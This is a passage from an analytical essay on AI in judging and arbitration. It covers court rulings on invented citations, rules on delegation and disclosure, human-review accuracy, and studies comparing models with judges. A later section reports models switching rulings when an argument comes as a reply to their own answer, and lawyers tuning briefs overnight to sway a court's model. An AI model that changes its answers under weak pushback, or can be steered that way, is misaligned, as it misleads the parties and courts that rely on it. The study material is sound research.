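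Both sides had agreed that Reynolds would have an assistant, paid R300 an hour, but they had never settled what the assistant would do. Milo took notes at the hearing, researched the law and discussed the merits with Reynolds. He then offered to write a rough draft while Reynolds was away in Cape Town. Reynolds said he had already told Milo what he meant to decide and how to structure the award. He also said he disagreed with parts of the draft and spent 15 hours considering and rewriting it.

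The court held that an arbitrator may use an assistant but may not delegate the decision, and that the question is whether he "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". It found that Reynolds had. Like the trial judge in *Loomis*, Reynolds was vouching for his own decision, but his time records supported his account and the sellers had no evidence against it.

Other rulings set similar limits on human help. Belgium's highest civil court allowed a tribunal's secretary to draft the award if the tribunal reviewed the file and then reviewed, corrected and validated the draft, according to a summary by the law firm Singleton Reynolds. The South African law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr describes a labour arbitration in which a "quality controller" added a paragraph about the remedy and the arbitrator approved it without applying her mind to the change. The Labour Court said that quality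 control must not usurp the arbitrator's role.

Reynolds's procedure was safer than the minimum set in the Belgian case. He had reached his conclusions before Milo started writing, so a different draft would probably not have changed who won. A tribunal can satisfy the Belgian rule even if it first forms a view when it reads its secretary's draft, and the draft may then influence its decision.

### An award built on invented authorities

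In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court applied the ban on delegation to AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*, annulling an arbitral award because of its AI-generated reasoning. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* describes it as the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award for this reason.

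The dispute was about payment for empty places in a Montreal residence for adults. The residence had signed contracts with a public health authority in August 2019, but its first resident didn't arrive until July 2022. It claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for the time in between. The contracts required it to send written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and the residence's trade association sent the notice in August 2024. The association argued that the 90-day limit was invalid because Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts from changing the legal time limit for a lawsuit, which was three years.

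The parties chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten names. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim, ruling that it was filed too late. In support, he cited an article, three court decisions and an arbitration award, none of which exists. The reference numbers he gave for the court decisions belong to cases on unrelated points. He cited the award as approving a 30-day limit in a contract, but the closest real decision concerned a 30-day limit set by the Labour Code.

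A Quebec court can't annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. It can do so if the arbitrator seriously breached the agreed procedure, so the judge, Martin Sheehan, had to explain why relying on AI would be such a breach. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that arbitrator decide.
2. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong.
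3. An arbitrator must keep her deliberations secret, so that the award reflects her opinion and nobody else's.
4. Every authority that Jeanniot relied on was invented, so he had probably delegated his authority and failed to review the result.
5. The breach was serious because the invented cases were central to his reasoning, and checking them might have led him to reconsider.

The health authority objected that no expert had testified that AI was involved. Sheehan replied that claimants in a civil case only had to show that AI was more likely than not involved. The authority also pointed to rulings upholding immigration decisions made with the help of a program called Chinook. Sheehan answered that the evidence in those cases showed that officers had made the decisions. Chinook just displays information from the files in a more convenient form.

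He also held that the dangers of AI are greater for decision-makers than for lawyers. A lawyer must check that her sources are real and accurate, but a judgment gets its authority from the judge's own justification. It therefore isn't enough that someone else could have justified the same result. Sheehan cited the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, which forbid judges from delegating decisions to a computer program, however capable it is.

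### How much help the Quebec ruling still allows

Sheehan didn't ban AI, and wrote that there is nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable tool. He said arbitrators may consult colleagues and have researchers, clerks, and help with translation and citations, but nobody else may take over writing the reasons. He added that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only minimally or on a less important issue.

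Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reads the ruling more generously, suggesting that AI drafting would not in itself have justified annulment if the arbitrator had independently confirmed that the authorities were authentic. That reading is hard to reconcile with the reason for the rule. If a model had picked the winner and written the reasons, and the arbitrator had only checked that the cases were real, the parties still wouldn't have received the decision they had agreed to accept.

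The weakest part of the judgment is its conclusion that the failure probably had an important effect on the result. Sheehan relied on a genuine Court of Appeal ruling when he rejected the claimants' other argument. That ruling held that a contract may require notice of a claim within 120 days without breaching the same article of the Civil Code, so the real law supported much the same conclusion as the invented cases. Another arbitrator had reached a different result on the same question, so the outcome wasn't certain, but Sheehan might well have reached the same result if he had checked the citations.

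That would matter more in some other countries. Mayer Brown explains that in England, the losing party would have to show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion. The stronger ground for annulling the award is that the parties were entitled to Jeanniot's own decision, right or wrong.

### The school-fees case

*FJL v TGO* (2026), which the High Court of South Africa decided in July, began when a wealthy divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge (usually a practising lawyer who sits temporarily) ruled that they should stay. He later ordered that his ruling take effect while the father tried to appeal, and the father challenged that second order.

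Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers filed a list of 11 errors in the acting judge's citations, although the table in the appeal judgment contains 12. The references given for some case names led to unrelated cases, and some quotations joined passages from different judgments. The acting judge also cited a case that doesn't exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs. He attributed some of the references to the mother's junior counsel, but the father's lawyers agreed that she hadn't supplied them.

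Two of the three appeal judges declined to discuss AI. They thought the order was correct, and both sides accepted that it was valid whatever the errors in the reasoning. The third, Judge Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the order but wrote separately. She considered AI the most plausible explanation, at least for the *Lubbe* citation, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. He hadn't yet had a chance to explain himself, and she thought it would be improper to question him in private.

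Section 34 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided "by the application of law" in a fair hearing before a court. Opperman reasoned that invented cases aren't law, because other people must be able to find the law and check it. The father was therefore entitled to have someone apply the real law to his case. She applied it herself, using genuine authorities, and reached the same result as the acting judge.

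The second part is about who decides. Opperman wrote that she would have found a breach of section 34 if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". That reasoning would apply even to a judgment with perfect citations, but it isn't binding on later courts because she couldn't reach that conclusion in this case.

She asked the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, to investigate the acting judge. In her view, a false authority is more serious when a judge introduces it, because no opponent checks a judgment the way they would check a lawyer's brief. Here an opponent did catch the errors, but only after the ruling, and he could pay a legal team to look for them. A parent without a lawyer would have been much less likely to notice them.

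### What should happen to the decision?

Earlier that month, the Supreme Court of India had been much stricter in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A tribunal in Mumbai had allowed insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans. Its ruling relied on six authorities with invented passages or false citations, and an appeal tribunal repeated them without noticing. The bank said its lawyers hadn't supplied them. The Supreme Court held that a decision is void if even "an iota" of hallucinated material enters the decision-making process, whether or not it affects the result.

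| Case | Errors | Did the court find that AI had decided? | What happened to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ARIHQ* | All five supporting authorities were invented | Yes, by inference | Annulled; the parties must choose a new arbitrator |
| *FJL v TGO* | Twelve citation errors, including one invented case | No | Upheld; one judge redid the legal analysis |
| *Pooja Ramesh Singh* | Six authorities with false citations or passages | It didn't need to | Set aside; the tribunal must decide again |

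The Indian rule is easy to apply, because nobody has to work out what a judge was thinking, and it gives judges a strong reason to check. But it can harm people who did nothing wrong. Under the same rule in South Africa, the order keeping the children at their school would have been overturned, even though all three appeal judges thought the order was right. Losing parties would also have a reason to search every judgment for one bad quotation.

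The rule also depends on whether a judgment contains false material, not on how much of the work the judge delegated. A carefully reasoned judgment would be overturned if the judge then added one invented case, but a model's accurate draft would stand even if the judge signed it without reading it.

The rulings differ partly because the courts had different powers. Opperman could redo the analysis because she was hearing an appeal. Sheehan wasn't allowed to decide the merits of the arbitration, so he could only uphold the award or send the parties back to start again. Where a higher court can decide the case itself, that seems the better remedy for a false citation, since the parties get a lawful decision without another round of proceedings. It is less satisfactory if nobody ever decided the facts, because an appeal court that reads only the papers can't easily replace a trial judge who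 should have listened to the witnesses.

### Do false citations prove delegation?

Mayer Brown reports that Jeanniot has since told *Global Arbitration Review* that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add further authorities, which he didn't check. This explanation does not appear in the Quebec Superior Court judgment.

If Jeanniot is right, the model didn't decide the case, because he had already reached his conclusion and different citations would probably not have changed it. He was still careless, and he gave the parties legal support for his reasoning that he hadn't read. The invented authorities, which the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman calls the "smoking gun", fit Jeanniot's account as well as they fit his having delegated the decision. It is striking that every one was false, but they would all have come from the same tool either way.

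The judges in the Reynolds case were much slower to infer misconduct from a mistake. They found that the arbitrator had made a "cardinal" error in thinking that neither side was relying on one of the conditions for a payment, when the sellers had argued in writing that the buyer hadn't disproved it. The error probably cost the sellers about R1.8 million in interest that the buyer admitted owing on an earlier payment. The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa still treated it as an honest mistake in a difficult case and let the award stand.

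The comparison isn't perfect, since people often misunderstand an argument but rarely invent a case with a plausible reference number by accident. So false citations are good evidence that someone used a model and didn't check its output, but much weaker evidence of who decided the case.

Suppose 100 arbitrators each use a model on one award. Twenty let it decide, and the other 80 use it only to find citations. Invented cases appear in half of the first group's awards and 10 percent of the second group's, so the model decided ten of the 18 awards with invented cases. If an award contains an invented case, there is then a 56 percent chance that the model decided it, which barely meets the civil standard of proof.

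Now suppose better models cut both error rates to a tenth. On average, one award from the arbitrators who delegated would cite an invented case, as would 0.8 from the others. An award that cites an invented case would still have a 56 percent chance of having been delegated, but 19 of the 20 delegated awards would cite none. These numbers are made up, and the real proportions could be very different, but the second result holds more generally. If courts look for delegation by looking for false citations, they will find less of it as models improve, even if judges and arbitrators delegate as much as before.

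### Delegation that leaves no trace

When people helped too much, they often left records. The sellers suspected Reynolds because of his bill, and emails between the labour arbitrator and her quality controller showed who had written the extra paragraph. If a judge pastes a case file into a chatbot at home, the parties receive no bill, and although the conversation may be stored somewhere, they don't know it exists and usually couldn't demand to see it. Software that detects AI-written prose wouldn't show whether the model decided the case, because the judge may have decided it herself and used the model only to improve the wording.

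Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* argues that a litigant would find it difficult, if not impossible, to enforce the right that Opperman described. South African judges' deliberations are confidential, and courts presume that judges keep their oath unless someone produces convincing evidence that they broke it. The best evidence would be in the judge's drafts, which the litigant can't see.

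One remedy is to make judges disclose their use of AI, but official positions on this vary widely. Under English guidance, judges don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, including work done with AI. New Zealand's guidance doesn't require them to disclose that they used a chatbot. But the Council of Europe's guidelines of December 2025 say that parties have a right to know which parts of a decision were produced with help from generative AI. Webber Wentzel found no binding rule anywhere that requires disclosure, though press reports suggest that South Africa may introduce one. Its draft policy would require judges to name any AI tool that contributed materially to a court document and say what it contributed.

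There are reasonable objections to requiring judges to disclose their use of models. Judges don't list what their clerks wrote, and a losing party might challenge a sound judgment because it mentions a chatbot. Some judges would probably stop using harmless tools, and others might keep quiet about them. But parties know that judges have clerks, whom courts hire and supervise, while they don't know whether a particular judge uses a model or for what. A disclosure duty would also make concealment a clear breach of the rules, whereas at present a judge can stay silent without saying anything false.

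If a judge discloses only that AI "assisted" with a judgment, readers can't tell whether it corrected commas or chose the winner. It would be more useful for her to say whether she had settled the outcome before asking for a draft, and whether the model had supplied any of the reasons. She could also keep a dated note of her provisional view, together with her prompts, under seal unless a higher court needed them. She would then have something like Reynolds's time records to support her account. Keeping these records wouldn't stop a judge who was determined to lie, but it might help an honest judge notice when she was about to ask a model for a decision she hadn't made.

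### Which tasks do official rules allow?

Nearly every official policy says that AI may support judges but not replace them. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published for England and Wales on 9 October 2026, says this in almost the same words and calls its approach "cautious but positive". It is meant mainly for the senior judges and officials who choose and oversee the tools. The separate guidance of October 2025 is more informative for individual judges. It says AI may be useful for summarising text and for administrative work, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge can't verify independently.

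Quebec's guidelines of September 2026 go further and bar judges from using AI for legal reasoning and for drafting reasons. This is stricter than the rule for human assistants in the Reynolds case, where Milo wrote a full first draft. Sheehan's point about discovering mistakes while writing gives some support for the difference. A human assistant who had sat through the hearing might come back and say that the planned reasons don't work. A model can also produce that objection, but a judge who asks it only for reasons why the tenant loses will probably get a fluent set, and could have got an equally fluent set for why the tenant wins.

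The ban may still be too broad. In 2023 Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had used the result in a judgment. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise that the paragraph was acceptable. He could have rejected a bad paragraph from his own knowledge, so the model did little more than save him some typing. A judge who writes out her findings and reasons in note form, and then has a model turn them into prose, has also done most of the work the ban is meant to protect. She would still need to check every sentence for changes of meaning.

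China's Supreme People's Court instead said in a December 2022 opinion that AI must not replace judges' decisions and that its output is for reference only. The same opinion encourages courts to build tools that recommend similar cases and help generate legal documents. It leaves most tasks open to AI but restricts the authority of the output. This approach is flexible but almost impossible to enforce case by case, because a judge who adopts every recommendation can truthfully say that each one was only for reference. The German banks in the SCHUFA case were similarly free to ignore a credit score.

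South African judges plan to start with the tasks they consider safest, which are recording and transcription, translation, case management and document summaries. They resolved to do so at a 2026 conference, according to the High Court of South Africa. They want the final policy to separate administrative work from deciding cases.

Summaries fit awkwardly on these lists because one that leaves out a crucial email can mislead a judge as badly as an incomplete timeline. A summary is safer if the judge has already read the file and can notice what is missing, but then it saves her much less time. A rule that allows summaries and bans drafting can therefore forbid a harmless use, such as the one Birss described, while allowing a more influential one.

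### Two practices close to the line

Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for small construction cases in which nobody needs to testify. As Milo (2026) explains in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, the software summarises the parties' submissions, the parties check the summaries for accuracy, and the software then drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises. Milo, a partner at the law firm Webber Wentzel, thinks arbitration can leave more to a model than courts can because it rests on the parties' consent.

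Consent answers much of the objection in *ARIHQ*. Jeanniot's parties had agreed to a decision by him and knew nothing about a model. Parties who choose the AI arbitrator know that software will write the first draft, and a builder owed a few thousand dollars may prefer a quick answer to a more personal one. But Mayer Brown notes that French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, so parties there couldn't agree to do without a human arbitrator. And a subcontractor who needs the work may have little choice about accepting a clause that the main contractor proposes.

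Unlike many others, the procedure also has the parties check the summaries, so someone who knows the case can spot a missing fact before the software proposes a result. The human arbitrator has a good basis for disagreeing too, because in a dispute without witnesses everything is in the file. But she decides the case only if she reads that file. If her fee covers an hour and the file takes three to read, she will probably have to trust the draft, and the model will have decided most of the case with her approval. The parties should know roughly how long her review will take before they agree to it.

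AI-drafted tentative rulings in Los Angeles raise the same issue, but without the parties' consent. A tentative ruling is a proposed decision that many California judges give the parties before or at a hearing so that they can focus on the points that matter. Both sides can challenge it before it binds anyone, which is a clear advantage over an AI-drafted final judgment. For example, a lawyer can point out at the hearing that the ruling misdescribes her best precedent.

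That protection depends on the parties being willing to object and the judge being willing to reconsider. A tenant without a lawyer may not know she can argue against a tentative ruling, or may assume the judge has already decided. In some California courtrooms, the tentative ruling becomes the court's order if nobody asks for a hearing. The judge may also find it harder to change her mind once she has given the parties an answer under her own name. If she reads the papers and picks the result before she sees the draft, she is doing roughly what Reynolds did. If she reads the draft first and nobody contests it, the model may have decided the request, even though the court calls the ruling tentative.

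### Rules that say little about good use

Most judicial guidelines list prohibitions and warnings without explaining how to use the tools well. A judge learns that she must stay responsible, verify the output and not delegate her decision, all of which she probably accepted already. The guidelines don't explain whether she should read the file before the summary, how to look for a case that the model left out, or what to do when a draft persuades her to change her mind.

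Brief guidelines are partly justified. Tools change every few months, so detailed instructions would soon be out of date. A list of approved uses might also encourage judges to trust those uses too much. An outright ban is at least clear, whereas a regulator would find it hard to enforce advice to use a model "carefully".

Still, training can cover what guidelines leave out. The course in the JudgeGPT trial encouraged judges to make requests whose answers they could easily check. South Africa's judges have promised continuing education in writing prompts and checking the results.

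A judge could note her own view first, then ask the model for the best argument for the other side instead of asking whether she is right. If she changes her mind, she could go back to the evidence or the cited case and write that part of the judgment herself. This would use up some of the time she had saved, but only in cases where the model had changed the result.

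## Should a person keep the final say where the model is more accurate?

Rules that require a person to review a model's output assume that her review improves it. She will usually catch some errors, but will also overrule some correct answers. If the model is much more accurate than she is on the question, she may spoil more answers than she corrects.

Suppose a model answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether a debt collector sued in time, and a person reviews its answer. Let *a* be the share of cases that the model gets right. When the model is right, the reviewer keeps its answer in a share *k* of cases, and when it is wrong, she corrects it in a share *c*. The final answer is right when she keeps a right answer or corrects a wrong one, so the accuracy of the pair is *ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

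Suppose she keeps 98 percent of the right answers and corrects half of the wrong ones. Over 1,000 cases, her review has these effects:

| Model's accuracy | Right answers she spoils | Wrong answers she corrects | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 50 | 93.2% |
| 96.2% | 19 | 19 | 96.2% |
| 99% | 20 | 5 | 97.5% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but her review improves the first model's results and worsens the third's. Review helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *a*(1 − *k*), which for her means the model must be right less than about 96.2 percent of the time. With the 99 percent model, her review would help only if she overruled fewer than about one right answer in 200. The students in the Los Angeles debt trial may have been close to break-even, since they did about as well with the model as it did alone.

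### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *k* and *c* as fixed, though both probably change as models improve. A reviewer who rarely finds an error may stop looking, and the errors that remain may be the hardest to spot, either of which would lower *c*. She may also overrule the model less often, which would raise *k*. If she approves everything, the pair is exactly as accurate as the model, and the court is paying for a review that doesn't improve accuracy.

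She doesn't have to review every case, either. Suppose the 99 percent model flags the 50 cases in 1,000 about which it is least certain, and six of its ten errors are among them. If she reviews only those 50, correcting three errors and changing about one right answer to a wrong one, accuracy rises from 99.0 to 99.2 percent. This works only if the model's confidence is a useful guide to where its errors are, which Demir's pilot gives some reason to doubt.

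Some errors also do more harm than others. In the last row of the table, the reviewer adds about 20 errors and removes five. Her review is still worthwhile if each error she removes does more than four times as much harm as each one she adds. A housing court might accept that trade if the five errors are wrongful evictions and the 20 each make a landlord wait another month.

A court can know that a model is right 99 percent of the time only if people independently decide a sample of the same cases. They would have to keep doing so, because accuracy can drop when a statute changes. This is a good reason for regular audits, but an audit doesn't require a person to have the final say in every case.

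A bigger difficulty is that the formula needs an answer key, and lawyers often disagree about what belongs in it.

### Models and judges on the same cases

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have twice given models a case that researchers had already tested on real judges. *Judge AI* used a simulated appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The issue was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

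Spamann and Klöhn had designed the experiment and run it on 31 US federal judges. They gave some judges an earlier ruling that required this proof, which favoured the commander, and gave others a ruling that did not require it. They also described the commander either as a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or as an unrepentant one who had ridiculed the tribunal. His attitude after the war was supposed to be legally irrelevant.

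Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions of the case. It tended to follow the earlier ruling, and the commander's character made no significant difference. The judges tended to be swayed by the commander's character, and the earlier ruling made no significant difference to them. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the ruling favoured conviction and the commander was sympathetic. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but about 40 percent of the judges did. A separate group of 91 law students had decided much as GPT-4o did.

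The human results are imprecise because the 31 judges were spread over four versions. GPT-4o also couldn't take in all the papers at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier ruling. Posner and Saran repeated the test with other models and settings, some of which could read everything. In 12 of the 14 repeats, the results were still closer to the students' than to the judges'.

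Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law would limit such damages to $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

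In half the versions, the case is in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In the other half, it is in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more sympathetic, for eight versions in all.

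GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each matched the answer key in all 200 runs. The judges matched it 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. This time sympathy had no significant effect on the models or the judges. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so they would probably do better in a real case, but 52 percent is still a poor result on a routine legal question.

### Were the judges wrong?

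If the answer key is right, GPT-5 made no errors in this test for a judge to correct. But the judges tended to depart from the key in one direction, by not imposing the cap. Under the key, it applied in 46 percent of their cases, but only 31 percent of them imposed it. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's looser standard. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages, and that the looser standard gave them room to avoid doing so.

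They also doubt that South Dakota law has only one correct answer. One judge there chose Kansas law, although both friends lived in Nebraska, because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened in Kansas. That choice imposed the cap, so a wish to compensate the victim can't explain it. It seems to reflect an ordinary disagreement about how to weigh the connections.

The Wyoming versions are a fairer test because the rule there is clear. If the four versions count equally, the judges followed the rule about 77 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the South Dakota standard. GPT-5's lead on the clear rule is therefore about 23 points, which is still large but roughly half the headline gap. A judge who doesn't apply a clear rule has either made a mistake or decided not to follow it.

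Formalists and legal realists have long disagreed about whether judges may disobey the law for good reasons. Formalists think judges should apply the law as it stands and leave changes to others. Realists reply that judges have always bent rules that lead to bad results, and that this helps keep the law acceptable to the public. *Judge AI* discusses a study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a statistical model could cut jailing by 41.9 percent without any increase in crime. The model was more accurate about flight risk, partly because many judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge.

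Posner and Saran conclude from the war-crimes test that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like law students, and few people think that students would make better judges. This conclusion seems premature, because the test didn't require judges' greater experience of witnesses and of how rulings work out in practice. Students may be just as good at applying an earlier ruling to agreed facts.

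The realist defence is much stronger when a judge states her real reasons. If she writes that a rule produces an injustice and explains why she won't follow it, the loser can appeal and a higher court can decide whether she was right. Nobody can correct her if the defendant's remorse sways her but she cites only precedent. None of the judges in the war-crimes test mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

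### When parties write for the machine

A party's right to be heard means little if the judge can't change her mind, but a judge who always sides with the better advocate isn't deciding for herself. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how strongly the quality of advocacy affects a model's rulings. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so both sides had a respectable case. Four models wrote 1,200 short arguments, half for each side. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges and made about 24,000 decisions.

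Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. Instead, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 percent of the time on average, depending on the judging model. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time.

The order of the arguments also affected the outcome, although it has no legal significance. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the two sides, the winner changed in 11 percent of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, and in 58 percent with a small version of GPT-5. Further tests suggested that some small models had seemed hard to sway only because they couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

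In another test, the judging models first decided a case without any arguments, then received an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides 11 percent of the time when it received the argument afresh, but 55 percent of the time when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. A lawyer who tests a model's advice by arguing back may therefore change its answer because of how the conversation is set up, even if her point is weak.

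No human judges took part, so the study can't show that models are easier to sway than people. Good advocates win more often before human judges too. The effect should also be smaller in easy cases. But the models seemed to respond partly to things that lawyers don't value. Two law graduates who compared the arguments both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the models did. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the models consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates' rankings are a rough guide, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

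The bigger difference is that a lawyer can test her brief on a model before filing it. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, expect lawyers to draft submissions that trigger a favourable assessment. If a lawyer knows which model the court uses, she can try 200 versions of her brief on it overnight and file the one that wins most often. She could learn, for example, that Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side with fewer arguments while the Qwen models favoured the side with more.

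Two large companies could both rehearse their arguments on the model, and their efforts might cancel out. A tenant who writes her own defence would be at a disadvantage unless the model is cheap and public and she knows she can rehearse too. A court could reduce the problem by running each case twice, with the parties' arguments in opposite orders, and sending it to a person if the winner changes. The court could also keep its choice of model secret, but the losing party would then know even less about how it lost. Once parties start writing for the model, it will probably be less accurate than it was on neutral case summaries.

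Requiring a model to give reasons offers some protection. Engel and colleagues point out that legal training, hopes of promotion and the prospect of an appeal all restrain human judges, while the only restraint models share with them is the duty to justify a result in legal terms. They tested seven models on 13 freedom-of-assembly cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models reached the court's result 75 percent of the time unaided, and did better when the researchers supplied the court's legal framework. This is encouraging, although some of the models may have seen the decisions in training. But a model that can write good reasons for either side can still do so when one side's arguments have influenced its answer.

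### Reasons to keep a human judge

The strongest argument for human judges is that their decisions are final. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2025), then head of civil justice in England and Wales, points out that people can challenge a government office's or company's decision in court, but have no one else to turn to after the court has ruled. He doubts that a model can be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, because its training determines its answers and it can't feel mercy. He concedes that upbringing shapes people too, and says he can see both sides.

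The argument about independence is more convincing when it is about who controls the model. A government that keeps losing cases could switch to another model or ask the supplier to adjust the one it has. It can't easily do the same with a judge it has no power to dismiss. A law could put the model under the courts' control, but few judges could tell whether a supplier's update had shifted the results.

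Mercy matters in sentencing but hardly at all in a dispute over a late parcel. Even in emotional cases, people differ about whether they want a human to decide. Vos used to say that people would never accept a machine's decision in such cases, but he now acknowledges that some parents in a custody dispute might prefer one because it would remove emotion from the decision.

The law also often leaves judges a choice. One careful judge could give a burglar 18 months and another could give the same burglar two years, without either making a mistake. A model that always gives the average of past sentences will match the record well, but calling it more accurate assumes that the average is the right answer.

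Vos worries that the law would stop developing if machines made all the decisions. The damages cap is a good example. It was still in force when the judges in that experiment took the test in 2017 and 2018, but the Kansas Supreme Court struck it down in 2019 because it violated the right to a jury trial. This doesn't prove that the judges who avoided the cap had applied the law correctly. But courts change the law partly because judges find a rule hard to defend in a real case, and GPT-5 applied the cap every time the key required it. The usual reply is that human appeal judges can still develop the law. But they would have less material to draw on if every lower court used the same model and none ever disagreed.

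A widely used model can also make the same mistake everywhere. In the car accident test, GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both friends lived, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Suppose a region's judges get 5 percent of 10,000 tenancy cases wrong, for reasons that vary from judge to judge. A model gets only 1 percent wrong, but all 100 errors affect tenants who pay rent in cash. Those tenants lose every time, and they can't hope for a different judge. But once someone discovers the mistake, the court can correct the model and reopen all 100 cases, whereas the judges' 500 scattered errors would mostly stay hidden. The risk is therefore a good reason to audit results by type of case, but it isn't enough to rule out machine decisions.

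### Reasons to let machines decide more

A person who insists on a human judge may have to wait years for one. Brazil's courts have an estimated backlog of 80 million cases, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*. In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, expects a "tsunami" of small and medium claims in England, because people without lawyers can now get a passable claim drafted almost for free. He says the civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year before the pandemic but no longer do, and he thinks taxpayers are unlikely to fund many more judges.

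The accuracy formula does not account for delay. Suppose human judges decide 98 percent of valid claims correctly, but one claimant in ten gives up during the wait. Only about 88 percent of people with valid claims then get what they are owed. A machine that decided immediately and was right 92 percent of the time would get more of them what they are owed. Vos gives the example of an injured person who waits two years for a judge to set damages on well-established principles, when a machine could have produced much the same figure immediately.

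This argument is strong, but it depends on there being no better way to shorten the queue. Courts could use models to sort papers, chase missing documents and encourage settlements, leaving judges more time to decide cases. Governments could also hire more judges, even if Briggs is right that they probably won't.

Consistency is a weaker argument for giving the model the final say than it first appears. GPT-5 gave the same answer whichever party was sympathetic, as the law requires. But if swapping the order of two arguments can change the winner, a model may treat like cases differently for reasons that nobody would think to look for. Two courts using different models could also disagree as often as two judges do.

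A court might have a person approve every machine decision, hoping to get the benefits of both. Vos doubts that this would last, because checking the advice in every case would be slow and expensive, so judges might come to simply endorse it. The losing party would then believe that a person had considered her case when nobody had. It would be more honest to tell her that a machine made the first ruling and give her an easy way to take the case to a human judge.

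Many people already seem to accept machine decisions in small disputes. Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, says that some 60 million people a year let eBay settle their disputes within 24 hours, and he very much doubts that humans decide them. According to Legal Futures, he sees no reason in principle to stop commercial parties from agreeing to a machine's decision. The AI arbitrator for construction cases is a cautious step in that direction. But a buyer who clicks "accept" on a shopping site doesn't expect a dispute, so she has hardly chosen how to resolve one.

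### Which decisions, and whose choice?

Some legal questions have answers that nearly every lawyer would accept, such as how much interest is due on a debt or which state's law applies under Wyoming's rule. If audits show that a model answers such a question more accurately than the available reviewers, having a person reconsider every answer will mostly add errors and delay. Other questions call for judgement, such as whether a parent may move abroad with a child. A model's ability to predict what judges would decide isn't a sufficient reason to let it decide these questions, because the parties are entitled to someone who can be persuaded that the usual answer is wrong in their case.

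A case that begins with applying a rule can later turn on disputed facts. For example, a tenant is three months behind with her rent, and nobody disputes the sum. Then she says that the landlord had promised to accept less until he fixed the roof, and someone has to decide whom to believe. *Judge AI* similarly suggests that machines might settle low-stakes disputes by applying rules mechanically if human judges can review the result. It also warns that a social consensus behind a rule can break down. The tenant should therefore be able to take her case to a judge without having to prove that the machine made a mistake.

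An ordinary appeal might not give her that. As Vos notes, English appeal courts don't allow an appeal simply because they would have seen the facts differently. If they deferred to a machine's findings in the same way, no person would ever decide whether the landlord had made the promise. So she would need a fresh hearing that she could afford.

Courts also exercise power over people who never agreed to be there, so a judge shouldn't introduce machine decisions on her own initiative. Vos says that in England the change would require legislation. Briggs calls the choice a "democratic question" and thinks the public, and taxpayers in particular, should answer it rather than judges. Judges know best what might go wrong, but they also have an interest in keeping their jobs.

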